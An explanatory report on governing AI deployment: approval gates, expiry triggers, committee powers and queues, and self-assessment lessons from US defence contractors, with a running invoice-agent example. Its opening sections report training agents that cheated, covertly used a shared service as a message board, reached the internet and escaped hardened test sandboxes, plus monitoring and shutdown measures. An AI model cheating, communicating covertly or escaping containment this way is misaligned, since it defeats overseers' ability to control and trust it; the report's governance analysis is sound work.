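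When OpenAI decided to resume on 7 July, it had repaired the package service, but it had trained the internal model while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. It later found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to this model. So the repairs closed the known holes but did not remove the model's tendency to look for new ones. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that this was as much a failure of alignment as of security. After an incident, reviewers therefore have to establish why the agent acted as it did, as well as how.

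The June decision probably looks worse in hindsight than it was, because responders expect to see hacking in a hacking test. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The practical remedy is to decide before a run which signals will end it. Contact between agents that are meant to be isolated would be a good candidate, because it is a warning sign whatever the task.

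Laboratories other than OpenAI have this problem too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth.

### The pauses of August and September

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

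A second reason for the slowdown was Astra, an upcoming model. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the top level in its rules. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a "Critical" one needs them during development, whether or not anyone plans to deploy it. So OpenAI had recognised before the incident that a review at release could come too late, but it required earlier safeguards only for models at the highest level.

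The August rules also covered models below that level. OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

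On 20 September, soon after the new monitoring began, an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

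If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, the staff took about five times as long as it allowed. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is useful, but a person still has to give the order. In September, detection was fast, and most of the delay came after a person had begun to look. If the staff spent that time deciding what to do, stopping the model faster would have shortened the delay only slightly.

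### Gates from research to staff use to release

Under the rules OpenAI published in November 2026, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The review covers the model and the safeguards around it. The table combines the account in 日本時事新聞 with OpenAI's guidelines for training.

| Gate | Evidence | Main protection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
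| Continuing a frontier training run | Structured safety documentation (OpenAI is still working on the framework) | Isolation from the internet, monitoring of all frontier models' output |
| From research to staff use | Tests of alignment and of how easily the model can be monitored, including replays of staff coding sessions | Alignment, misuse filters, monitoring of all use, automatic review of risky actions |
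| From staff use to release | More safety tests, automated attacks, a review of alerts from staff use, outside testing for the most capable models | Alignment, misuse filters, investigation of suspicious accounts |

The middle gate is the biggest change from a single release review. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure. A mistake at this stage could damage the systems OpenAI uses to build and monitor later models. The replays help because they resemble that work more than an exam does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists them alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each kind of evidence.

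For the first gate, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Under such a rule, someone would have had to explain in writing on 7 July why it was safe to continue, and the late-May observations would have been hard to leave out. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

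The argument for training safely depends heavily on containment, so OpenAI tests that too. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments that the company's strongest models try to break out of. Those models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training. These results are much more informative than finding no weaknesses would have been. But the tests use today's strongest models, and the environment has to contain the next model, which may be better at escaping, so the tests need repeating as training proceeds.

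Comparisons between laboratories depend on what each one means by deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies commonly specify when to run evaluations, for example before deployment, during training and after deployment, and when to halt development. If "deployment" means public release, such a policy can let staff use a model without requiring approval first. OpenAI's documents differ from one another. Its November stages cover all internal use, while its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet Californian and EU law, applies to internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

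OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can check decisions at each stage. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes outside assessors who now work inside the company.

A company building on a rented model can follow the same sequence on a small scale. The invoice agent could start with a copied mailbox and a payment tool that moves no money, then draft replies for a few real suppliers, and only later prepare real payments. The first gate comes before anyone connects the agent to a live system. A tester who used the real payment credentials for convenience would repeat OpenAI's mistake, because the test itself could then cause the loss.

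### What ends an approval

Six kinds of event should prompt a company to ask whether its approval of an AI system still holds:

- a new model version, because the old test results describe a different model
- a new tool, because it adds to what an attacker could make the system do
- a wider permission, because it can raise the possible loss without any change to the software
- a new data source, because outsiders may be able to write in it
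- a new group of users, because they may have different access rights or give the system different work
- an incident, because it may disprove something the reviewers believed

An incident at another company or a newly published attack can also be a reason to repeat the review. For example, an approval that relied on Claude Opus 5's results against Gray Swan's earlier attacker would have needed another review once the stronger one existed.

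When a change reopens a review, the reviewer can limit the new work to the findings that the change affects. A new model version, for example, makes the prompt injection results doubtful, but a payment limit enforced by ordinary code still works. If every small update took as much work as the first review, builders would soon stop reporting updates.

Frontier developers have similar triggers. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety reports for EU purposes if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. At least every six months, it also considers whether the reports for its most capable models need updating.

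### Writing the assumptions into the approval

An approval is easier to withdraw if it states what it depends on. Each assumption should be a fact that somebody can check, with a consequence agreed in advance if it no longer holds. The approval for the invoice agent might include the following.

| Assumption | Check | If it stops being true |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs on the tested model version | Software compares the version in each log entry | The agent stops until the new version passes its tests |
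| A clerk starts every payment | The payment system rejects requests without a clerk's login | Payments stop and the full review reopens |
| The agent can read only the mailbox and the finance database | A weekly permission export, compared with the approved one | The security team removes the extra access, then investigates |
| No supplier can obtain another's prices | Staff reports and a monthly test | Replies wait for a clerk until a retest succeeds |

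"The agent remains secure" would be useless in the first column, because nobody could tell when it had become false. The third column, which states the consequence, matters just as much. In June, OpenAI's responders learned that its agents were using a shared service as a message board, and had to decide under pressure whether that mattered. A written consequence would have settled the question before anyone was waiting for the evaluation's results.

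Automatic stops sometimes interrupt legitimate work, because some alarms are false. OpenAI deliberately made the first safeguards for its long-running model cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less often. False alarms are less of a problem for the invoice agent than for most systems, since delaying a payment until the afternoon usually does little harm.

### Choosing an expiry date

Triggers work only if someone notices the change, so an approval also needs a fixed end date. Revenue NSW's old assessments of its garnishee systems show what can happen without one.

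A simple model gives some idea of how long an approval should last. Let C be the cost of a repeat review, λ the number of dangerous changes per year that nobody notices, and h the expected loss per year from each one until a review finds it. If reviews take place every T years, a change goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average. The total cost per year is

C/T + λhT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2C/(λh))

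Suppose a repeat review of the invoice agent costs $5,000, one dangerous change slips through every ten years, and each costs $100,000 a year. The best interval between reviews is then T = √(10,000/10,000), or one year. If that yearly loss were four times as large, the best interval would be six months.

The model assumes that each review finds every dangerous change, which is optimistic, and nobody knows λ. But because of the square root, a guess that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval only by a factor of two, so a company can choose a reasonable date from rough figures. It matters more that the agent stops on that date unless someone renews the approval, because a reminder email alone is easy to ignore.

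### Suppliers that change the model

A company can't reopen a review for a change it doesn't know about, so it should first request a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, instead of a general name that always points to the latest. The contract can also require the supplier to give notice before changing or retiring that version. Because retirement will eventually force a change, the company should put the date in its calendar and test the replacement while the old version still runs.

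A version name doesn't fully guarantee that the company is still using the system it approved. For example, some requests to Claude Fable 5.1 go to an older model, and a supplier can change its filters without changing the name. The company can look for such changes by running the same set of attacks every night. Suppose the approved agent resisted all 200 attacks in the set. If a change lets 2% of such attacks succeed, one night's run has a 98% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.98^200). If the rate is only 0.2%, the chance is 33%, so one run will probably miss a change that small. Both figures assume independent attempts, so they are somewhat optimistic.

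### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem, because makers of medical AI want to improve their products after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need one.

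The invoice agent's approval could include a plan for new versions of the same supplier's model. The builder might have to repeat the original 60 attack scenarios five times each, and no attack could cause a payment or leak a price. A tester would then spend a day devising new attacks. If both steps went well, the new version would handle a tenth of the emails for two weeks, with the old version ready to take over. The plan would not cover new tools or permissions.

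The limited rollout is there because the builder wrote the tests for an older model. Like OpenAI's long-running model, a more persistent invoice agent might fail in ways those tests don't cover, so a plan suits small upgrades better than a new kind of model. If the supplier advertises that its new version can work alone for days, the company should treat it as a different system, even if only one digit of the name has changed.

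### Five changes to the invoice agent

Suppose that in the year after approval the company considers the following changes, one at a time.

| Change | Does it reopen the review? | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new version of the model | In part | Follows the change plan, or repeats the attack tests if there is none |
| Finance corrects the postal address in the footer that ordinary code adds to replies | No | Nothing beyond the normal change record |
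| The agent gets access to delivery notes that suppliers upload | In part | Checks who can write in them and what else is in the folder, then tests them with hidden instructions |
| Staff at a subsidiary start using the agent | In part | Signs in as one of them and tries to reach the parent company's data |
| Invoices under $500 no longer need a clerk | Yes, in full | Repeats the review and gets a new risk acceptance |

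The existing signature doesn't cover letting the agent pay invoices under $500 without a clerk, because the company approved the agent on the assumption that a clerk starts every payment. Without the clerk, an agent that reads strangers' emails could pay out money with nobody checking, which breaks Meta's Rule of Two. The testers also never had to ask how many bad payments would get through in a month without that check. The finance department would probably still see this change as the most harmless, because the amounts are small and the agent needs no new software or access. With 25 payments a day, the most it could misdirect in a day is $12,500, a quarter of the figure in the original design. The head of accounts payable may still decide that the time saved is worth the risk.

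## Who should decide, and what does a governance committee add?

One named person should decide whether to deploy an AI system, and that person should be senior enough to answer for any loss the system causes. A governance committee can improve the decision by bringing in people who know things the decider doesn't. It can also delay the decision for months or leave nobody clearly responsible for it. Whether the committee helps depends largely on its powers and how many cases it receives.

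### Advising, approving, vetoing and hearing appeals

An advisory committee gives its opinion to whoever decides. An approving committee has to say yes before a system goes live. A committee with a veto can stop a launch that would otherwise go ahead, and an appeals committee acts only when somebody disputes a decision.

Requiring a committee's approval differs from giving it a veto when the committee does nothing. If the committee responsible for the invoice agent cancels its June meeting, an agent that needs approval waits until July. With only a veto in place, the agent goes live in June without anyone on the committee having looked at it. Approval therefore makes sense where an unexamined launch could do serious harm, and a veto where delay usually does more harm than a mistake would.

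One committee can hold several of these powers, but some combinations work badly. For example, a committee that rejected the invoice agent can't fairly hear the builder's appeal. Microsoft avoided this problem by sending disputed releases to two executives.

Organisations also write rules that confuse who holds which power. The UK government's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a model for public bodies, has a departmental assurance board that "approves go-live". But its chart of responsibilities makes the senior responsible owner, a senior official, accountable for the go-live decision and lists the board among those the official consults. If the board and the official disagree, each can cite the document to claim the final decision. The chart is probably the better guide, since the model elsewhere calls for a single accountable owner.

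### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, it reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others.

The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, accepts the residual risk and makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group can't block a launch by delaying its advice. Leadership appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs, and appoints the members to renewable one-year terms. The leaders who receive a member's objections therefore also decide whether to renew that member's term, and a member who often objects could lose the seat within a year.

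The group has more influence than the word "advisory" suggests, because it also helps decide what the review covers. It approves the threat models, decides whether the framework covers a model in doubtful cases, and assesses whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Leadership could reject a finding of "High" capability, but that would be harder to explain than rejecting ordinary advice, because the finding triggers published safeguard requirements.

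The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and can review them and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision, but only if the directors learn of it in time.

OpenAI's rules require it to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendation. The rules set no quorum and don't require the group to record dissent. Outsiders usually see only the conclusion. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release. The announcement doesn't identify who made the decision or what the advisory group recommended, so readers can't tell whether leadership followed the group's advice.

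These arrangements may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates to 2023.

The staff who supply the group's evidence may also matter as much as its formal powers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that both accounts agree that separate leaders now handle areas such as cyber and biological risk. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. Constantin's original article argued that no single team had an overview of all the risks any longer. If that is right, the advisory group has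 become more important, because it is one of the few places where specialists in different risks have to compare their findings.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, centres on Risk Reports and includes procedures for external review. The reports assess overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic can use a report to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

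A company under commercial pressure will find marginal risk a tempting argument, because it can nearly always point to a competitor. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy therefore added a requirement that the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk. Their approval power under this requirement covers only that kind of decision. An earlier version of the policy relied on other internal measures, including a designated Responsible Scaling Officer.

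OpenAI's framework handles the same temptation differently. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are useful, but the decision still goes through the usual process, with no extra approver.

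Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version, since replaced, named the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that could review and approve the company's plan for a model that had reached an alert threshold. This gives the councils more formal power than OpenAI's group, which advises, but the difference may be smaller in practice because a company's executives can usually change an internal council's membership or rules.

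### Two Australian boards

The New South Wales AI Review Committee cannot stop a project. Agencies have to refer their highest-risk systems to it, but according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*, the agencies keep full authority over the decision.

The committee has twelve members, including academics, a privacy officer, a senior police officer and the state's chief digital officer. Most come from outside the government, which makes the committee's advice harder to dismiss as internal politics. One member, Ajoy Ghosh, works mainly in cyber security, and a few others have some background in it. That may be enough for a committee that also considers fairness, privacy and law, but a security review that relied on this committee alone would depend heavily on Ghosh's attendance.

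Under WA Government (2025), projects go to Western Australia's AI Advisory Board based on cost, funding source and residual risk, criteria similar to those New South Wales used in 2022. The board is weaker still, because its advice isn't binding and an agency may proceed with its project during the review.

That is reasonable for a project still in design, because the board has months to respond before anyone uses the system. Agencies are supposed to repeat the assessment at several milestones, including just before going live. But if a project first reaches the board at that last milestone, the advice could come after the system has already caused harm. A rule that lets design and testing continue during a review, but delays launch until the review is finished, would remove this problem with little disruption.

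| Body | Main power | If it objects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Leadership may proceed, and the board may reverse the decision | The CEO or a designee |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (version 3.0) | Approve decisions that rest partly on marginal risk | The company lacks the approval its policy requires | Both bodies must agree |
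| Google DeepMind's councils (February 2025) | Review and approve response plans | The plan lacks approval | An internal governance body |
| New South Wales AI Review Committee | Advises after compulsory referral | The agency may proceed | The agency |
| Western Australia's AI Advisory Board | Advises | The agency may proceed, even before the advice arrives | The agency, where a named executive approves the self-assessment |

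Some bodies are even less involved in the decision. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) describes OpenAI's plan for a Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced cyber defenders would advise the company's teams. Such a council can contribute expertise, but it shouldn't be counted as a check on any particular release.

### The GPT-4 test in India

A committee's formal power matters little if a launch can happen without its knowledge. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models before public release. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in June 2024 that, according to the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had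 not yet released.

Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although the board approved them later. OpenAI's comment for the article defended its safety record in general terms.

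Keach Hagey later reported in The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's independent directors heard about the missing approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. A director asked for proof that the joint board had approved three GPT-4 features and found that it had approved only one.

There is no good evidence that the India test did serious harm, and a small trial is a sensible way to introduce a new model. But the later approval was worth much less than earlier approval would have been, because the board was considering something that had already happened. The episode also shows why a committee needs a technical way to block a launch. At the invoice company, the security team could withhold the agent's live credentials until the approval is on file. The payment tool then wouldn't work for a builder who forgot about the committee or hoped to avoid it.

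### Members, evidence and dissent

The committee for the invoice agent needs people who know about security, payments, privacy law and the daily work of the accounts department. Five members are probably enough. The builder and the head of accounts payable should attend to answer questions and then leave, because both want the agent to go live.

Conflicts of interest can be less obvious than this. One member of the New South Wales committee heads Digital NSW, which is responsible for technology platforms across the government. Another commands a branch of the state's police and chairs the force's AI ethics board. Their knowledge is a good reason to include them, but it would be sensible for them to step aside when the committee considers a system from their own organisation.

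A quorum should depend on roles as well as numbers. If any three of five members can decide, the committee could approve the agent with nobody from security present. A better rule is to require three members, including the security specialist or a named substitute.

The members also need more than the builder's slides, because an advisory body that sees only a summary is mostly judging how well it was written. They should be able to read the full test report, question the testers without the builder present, and ask for another test. OpenAI's group can do much of this, since OpenAI lets it request deeper research and seek independent expert opinions.

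Recording dissent takes almost no effort. If four committee members favour launching the invoice agent and one thinks the price leak needs another test, the decider should receive that objection in the member's own words, because a summary such as "the committee supports deployment" would hide it. If prices do leak later, the company can use the record to see whether anyone predicted it and why the others disagreed.

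Each case needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the committee misses it. In Western Australia the project continues, whereas OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious monitoring alerts defaults to a pause. For the invoice agent, a sensible default would be to send the case to the finance director, who can wait for the committee's advice or decide without it, but has to record which.

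Committees are also too slow for emergencies. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent risks, but even that involves a report, a chair and the company's leadership. Stopping a system should require less agreement than starting one. The finance staff can use their stop switch without asking anyone, but restarting the invoice agent after a serious incident should require approval from the person who accepted the risk.

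It is probably best if only someone senior to the business owner can overrule the committee, in writing and with a copy to the board or internal auditor. If nobody could overrule it, the committee would in effect make the decision, and responsibility would be divided among five people. If the head of accounts payable could, the committee's advice might have no effect whenever it was inconvenient.

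### How a queue forms

Even a well-designed committee becomes a problem if too many cases reach it. Suppose a committee can finish μ cases a month on average and λ new ones arrive. If cases arrive at random, take a random time to finish, and go through one at a time, the average time from arrival to decision, in months, is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The committee has an average of λW cases pending. For a committee that can finish ten cases a month, the formula gives the following.

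| New cases a month | Average time to decision | Cases in hand | One case in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 months | 1 | 0.6 months |
| 8 | 0.5 months | 4 | 1.5 months |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 | 3 months |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 | 6 months |

When the caseload rises by less than a fifth, from 8 cases a month to 9.5, the average time to decision quadruples, because a committee with little spare capacity takes a long time to recover from a busy week. At ten cases a month or more, the backlog keeps growing.

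Real committees differ from the model. One that meets monthly adds an average wait of half a month for the next meeting, while one that can work longer hours when busy will cause shorter delays than the formula predicts. The pattern is still a good guide, so a committee that looks fully occupied is probably already causing long delays.

Incomplete submissions make things worse. If the committee returns a fraction r of cases for more evidence, and each comes back as a new piece of work, the average total time with the committee becomes

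W = 1/((1 − r)μ − λ)

With 8 new cases a month and 15% of cases returned, the delay is 1/(8.5 − 8), or two months, the same as if 1.5 more new cases arrived each month and none were returned. If 20% are returned, the committee can never catch up. Someone should therefore check that each submission is complete before it joins the queue. For the invoice agent, this check might take an hour.

If the agent would save the company $10,000 a month, a two-month delay costs it $20,000. That is the most the deeper review was worth in the earlier calculation, and it doesn't include the cost of the review itself.

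The cheapest remedy is usually to sort cases into tiers first, so that fewer reach the committee. If a single reviewer handles 1.5 of the 9.5 monthly cases, the average time for the rest falls from two months to half a month. In the UK government's model, common uses have pre-approved routes, and assurance boards run clinics that could settle some questions before a formal submission. Adding capacity also works, but the committee would have to be able to finish 11.5 cases a month for the same improvement.

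### Evidence from software approvals

The best-known evidence on approval boards comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (2018), by DORA's founders Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, compared teams that needed approval from outside the team, such as a manager or a change board, with teams that relied on review by colleagues or had no approval process.

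Teams that needed outside approval released software less often, took longer to deliver changes and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. DORA's 2019 survey also found no sign that more formal approval processes were associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents whose organisations had such processes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

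This seriously challenges the assumption that another signature makes a system safer, but the surveys show only correlations. A company may create a board because it has had several bad failures, which would make boards look worse than they are. The answers are also self-reported, and a failed change in these surveys typically means something like an outage or a hurried repair. A board that prevented one large theft every ten years would barely affect that measure.

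The comparison with AI systems is closer for routine updates than for major launches. A team may change its software many times a week, and outsiders can seldom say much about a small edit. The first launch of an agent that can make payments is rarer and raises questions of law, money and security that the builders may not be able to answer. Forsgren and colleagues also found that requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with delivery performance. This is consistent with keeping routine model updates away from the committee and sending it the launches that could do serious damage.

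There is less evidence about AI developers' own committees, because developers publish few records of what those committees rejected or changed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assess the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, with risk governance as one of four areas. Such an assessment can find gaps in what companies promise, but it can't show whether a committee would notice an unapproved test. The India episode suggests that good rules can fail in this way. More useful evidence would be a yearly count of the cases a committee reviewed, the conditions it added, the times leadership overruled it, and the incidents in systems it had approved.

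### Shared responsibility and conflicts between reviewers

Critics of committees argue that when five people approve something, none of them feels responsible for it. Each may assume that another member has read the test report. For example, a careful reviewer working alone might have a 70% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If five committee members each look at the case quickly and independently have a 20% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, slightly worse than the single reviewer's. The chance is lower still if they all rely on the same misleading summary.

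Defenders of committees reply that no single reviewer, however careful, can spot every flaw. The invoice agent's security reviewer wants to keep copies of every attachment the agent reads, so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. But a privacy lawyer may know that some suppliers attach identity documents the company has promised to delete. The reviewer also wants to hold payments overnight, but the accounts department may have agreed to pay certain suppliers on the same day. Both conditions are good security practice, yet both could fail within a week of launch because they conflict with commitments the reviewer didn't know about.

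Frontier developers face similar conflicts. OpenAI had to protect against people who would misuse Astra and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, including for people doing legitimate defensive work. A specialist in misuse, a specialist in alignment and someone who works with defenders could reasonably disagree about how strict the safeguards should be, and each would have knowledge the others need.

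Both arguments seem right. The committee is good at finding conflicts between specialists' conditions, but it is a poor substitute for the careful reading that one reviewer should already have done. The company can give each member a specific part of the evidence to read and comment on in writing before the meeting. If the five members each spend three hours on the invoice agent, their time costs $1,500 at $100 an hour. That is reasonable for a system that could lose the company $1 million, but far too much for one whose deeper review would be worth $200.

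For the proposal to let the agent pay invoices under $500 without a clerk, for example, the head of accounts payable would make the case and the security reviewer would report what the new tests found. The payments specialist on the committee might point out that a dishonest supplier could split one large invoice into twenty small ones, which the reviewer had not tested. The committee would then advise adding a limit per supplier, with one member still opposed. The finance director would read both opinions, decide, and sign.

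## When is self-assessment enough, and where does it fail?

Most AI systems will never come before a committee, and many will get only a self-assessment, which is a review by the team or organisation responsible for the system. The builder of the invoice agent might fill in a form for the company's security team, or the company might declare to its suppliers that the agent is secure. A supplier would regard the security team's review as a self-assessment, even though the team is independent of the builder. Some laws, including the EU AI Act, accept self-assessment for many systems.

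Self-assessment can be enough for a system that can do little harm, if the questions have factual answers and someone outside the team checks some of those answers. It has a poor record when a favorable answer is worth money and nobody checks it.

### The argument for self-assessment

The people who built a system usually know it best. The invoice agent's builder knows which parts the team wrote in a hurry and which odd trial result nobody explained. An outside tester might spend a week without discovering either.

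But a builder's blind spots affect the assessment as well as the design. If the builder assumed that only finance staff could add bank accounts to the supplier file, that assumption shaped the agent's permissions and will also shape the answers on the form. Suppose the builder overlooks 30% of serious flaws. A second reviewer who is equally good but misses flaws independently of the builder would reduce the share overlooked to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the builder rechecks the work and overlooks the same flaws, the share stays at 30%.

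Self-assessment is also fast and takes little work, because nobody has to wait for a reviewer or explain the system to one. Some of this saving can come from skipping checks, though. A builder can answer "Is the agent's access appropriately restricted?" in ten seconds, while exporting the account's permissions and comparing them with the task might take an hour. Somebody making that comparison would notice that the agent can edit bank details. A form full of vague questions is quick to complete mainly because it lets the builder skip this work, and if nobody checks the answers, the builder has little reason to do it.

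Finally, self-assessment keeps responsibility with the system's owner. If a central team approves everything, builders may start to treat security as that team's problem. But the owner is also under the most pressure to launch. A head of accounts payable who has promised savings this quarter will find it easy to believe that a doubtful safeguard works. Responsibility makes owners more careful only if they expect someone to discover wrong answers.

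There is little direct evidence from AI on how to weigh these arguments, but in older fields of security, auditors have checked what organisations declared about themselves.

### What auditors found at US defence contractors

US defence contractors that keep sensitive government documents on their own networks must meet 110 NIST security requirements to protect them. For a long time, the Department of Defense relied mostly on contractors' own statements that they met these requirements.

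In 2019 the department's inspector general tested this. Auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, but only nine had contracts they could evaluate, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a summary by the defence industry association NDIA. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) lists deficiencies at those nine, including failures to use multifactor authentication, enforce strong passwords, and find and fix vulnerabilities. Inside Defense reported that the military services and defence agencies had no process for verifying contractors' security. Nine contractors are too few to show how common each failing was, but the contractors had agreed to take these basic measures.

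The Department of Defense responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which aimed to move away from "self-attestation", according to its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). The first version required an outside or government assessment of every contractor in the programme. A 2021 revision let some lower-risk contractors certify themselves again, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The revised programme has three levels.

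| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | An outside firm for the first 110, then government assessors for the other 24, every three years |

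A self-assessed score can be far from the truth. The clearest example is a contractor called MORSECORP, which gave itself 104 points out of a possible 110. An outside audit put the score at −142 and found that the company had failed to implement 78% of the required measures, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. (Scores can be negative because a company loses several points for some missing measures.) MORSECORP kept reporting 104 after it learned the result. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims, although the settlement did not indicate that anyone had stolen data. MORSECORP is probably not typical, since its case ended up in court.

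Surveys by companies that sell compliance services cover more contractors. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the average self-assessed score rose from −25 in 2022 to +51 in 2026. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reports that contractors' confidence in the accuracy of their scores fell significantly as the scores rose. Without outside checks, nobody can tell whether security improved, contractors scored themselves more generously, or both. In the same 2026 survey, only 63% of contractors said they had adopted multifactor authentication, seven years after the inspector general criticised contractors for not using it consistently.

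SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* describes another survey in which 96% of contractors were confident their score would withstand a review, but only 60% had a current score on file.

Outside assessments may be the best test of whether contractors judge their own readiness correctly. In a study that MeriTalk reported on, 63% of contractors that had gone through one said they passed on the first attempt. Nearly all had used outside help to prepare, and few would have booked an assessment if they expected to fail. So perhaps a third of these contractors were wrong about being ready, although these figures are also self-reported.

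### Why the Pentagon suspended outside checks

On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the phase of its programme that would have made outside assessments a general requirement about four months later. Contractors now assess themselves, and government assessors check a selection.

SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the requirement would drive many companies out of defence work. There were also too few assessors. The Department of Defense had estimated that 8,350 medium and large contractors would need an outside assessment. Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) cites experts who said the programme needed thousands of assessors but had only around 100. If each contractor needs a new assessment every three years, 100 assessors would each have to complete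 about 28 a year. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, had warned in March in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that the department had no documented plan for dealing with a shortage of assessors.

Contractors complained most about cost. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites Small Business Administration estimates that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600, about a third less, with a self-assessment. Most of the $388,600 presumably pays for the security work, which a contractor that assesses itself honestly still has to do.

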